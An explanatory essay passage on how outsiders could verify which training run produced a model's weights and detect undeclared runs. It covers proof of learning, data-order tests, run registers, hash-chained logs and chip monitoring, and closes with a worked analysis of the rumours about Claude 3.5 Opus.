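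One of those problems is how to prove that certain weights came from a declared run. The starting point is "proof of learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether it reaches the checkpoint at the end. Faking the record is supposed to take at least as much work as real training.

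Two chips rarely do the arithmetic in the same order, so repeating the training gives a result close to the next checkpoint but not identical to it. The inspector has to accept small differences, and other researchers soon found ways to forge records that stayed within that margin. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud added a test that can catch a developer who lies about the training data, because a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. The next year Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got different types of chip to repeat training exactly by recording how the first chip rounded its numbers. Their largest model had 117 million weights, while DeepSeek-V4 has nearly 14,000 times as many.

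A statistical method published in 2025 by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues doesn't require repeating the training. It relies on the fact that a language model remembers text it saw late in training a little better than text it saw early. If how well a model remembers each text follows the shuffled order of one particular run, the model almost certainly descends from that run. The method worked on dozens of modified versions of public models with up to 12 billion weights. It could tie a released model to a declared run, but the tester needs the order of the training data, which an outsider doesn't have for a secret run.

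All these proofs can only show that a declared history is true, so they cannot reveal a model the company has not declared. Finding such a model requires records that cover everything the company does.

A register of large training runs would be the simplest such record. Before starting a run above a certain size, the company would report how much computing it planned to use, where and when. Afterwards it would report whether it had released, kept or deleted the model. Existing laws create only parts of this, such as New York's register of companies and the EU's notice for models meant for its market. A full register would still omit any run that the company failed to file, and any model that it made from a registered one with little computing. Public entries would also reveal a company's plans to rivals, though the registrar could publish totals instead.

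Inspectors could use computing logs to find an unfiled run if the company could not rewrite the logs unnoticed. A standard way to ensure this is to use hashes, short codes that change completely if anything in a file changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and every day the company gives the latest hash to an outside body. If the company alters its March entries in June, the later hashes no longer match the ones the outside body holds. The method does not show whether an entry was accurate when the company wrote it. If the company logged a huge secret model as "experiment 4,172", the hashes would still match, and an inspector would need to compare the entry with a snapshot from the chips to find the model.

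Giving an inspector more to see also gives thieves more to steal. A store of snapshots from every chip would contain a company's most valuable weights, and built-in software that can copy weights would attract spies. Keeping only hashes of the snapshots would be much safer, because nobody can rebuild a model from a hash. But if the company then deleted the model, the inspector would know that something had existed but could not test it.

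In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that if one method fails, another might still work. They acknowledge that many of the devices still have to be built or properly tested by people trying to fool them.

### How to judge a rumour: the case of Claude 3.5 Opus

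Until something like this exists, outsiders have to judge rumours with the evidence they have. A few rules help:

1. Split the rumour into separate claims and judge each one.
2. Trace each claim to the first person who could have known it. Repeats don't count.
3. Read denials closely, including the dates.
4. Ask what else could have produced the same evidence.
5. Don't assume that a name always refers to the same model.

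Claude 3.5 Opus is a good test case because the rumour became detailed and the company responded to part of it. Anthropic had planned to release the model in 2024. *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a January 2025 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Anthropic instead released an improved version of its mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on October 22. Within a week, according to the article, people noticed that 3.5 Opus had vanished from Anthropic's website, and some speculated that the new Sonnet was a checkpoint from a failed Opus run.

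In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company still planned to release 3.5 Opus but gave no date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. In December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in the SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Laws* that the model had performed well. They said Anthropic used it to generate training data and score answers for the new Sonnet, which improved a lot while costing about the same to run. They argued that selling the more expensive Opus as well would have made no economic sense.

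The rumour contains at least four claims: Anthropic trained 3.5 Opus, the results were disappointing for the cost, Anthropic used the model to help train the October Sonnet, and Anthropic then discarded 3.5 Opus.

There are fewer independent sources than there seem to be. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and Patel and colleagues cite none in the passage about Opus. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites anonymous insiders for the disappointing results, but its wording is so close to Bloomberg's that it is probably the same account. The Algorithmic Bridge says SemiAnalysis "uncovered" the link to Sonnet but adds no evidence of its own.

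The missing web page is almost useless for working out what happened to the model, because the page would have changed in the same way whether Anthropic had cancelled the model, delayed it or was using it in secret. In a Bloomberg passage that Willison quotes, an Anthropic spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked.

In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. This denial may not refute the SemiAnalysis account, which is about the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, because Amodei was apparently writing about the original. He places the training 9 to 12 months before the essay, in early 2024, and writes elsewhere in it that 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which means June 2024. He may have meant both versions, but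 the text doesn't establish that.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips for bigger models that are "not yet ready" or took several attempts. This is consistent with the rumour but does not confirm it.

The Algorithmic Bridge argues, from plausibility rather than evidence, that OpenAI must also have been keeping a giant GPT-5 as a private teacher and might never release it. The article calls this "pure speculation". That August, OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that had apparently taken less computing to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI may still have had a giant private teacher, but the name GPT-5 did not identify it.

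Anthropic very probably trained 3.5 Opus. It had announced the model by name, two outlets reported that training had finished, and Amodei never denied it. The model was probably too expensive for what it offered, which would reconcile Bloomberg's disappointment with SemiAnalysis's praise. The claim that it helped to train the October Sonnet is plausible but comes from one outlet, which gave no source. The next Opus that Anthropic released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and there is no public evidence of whether Anthropic kept or discarded the weights of 3.5 Opus.
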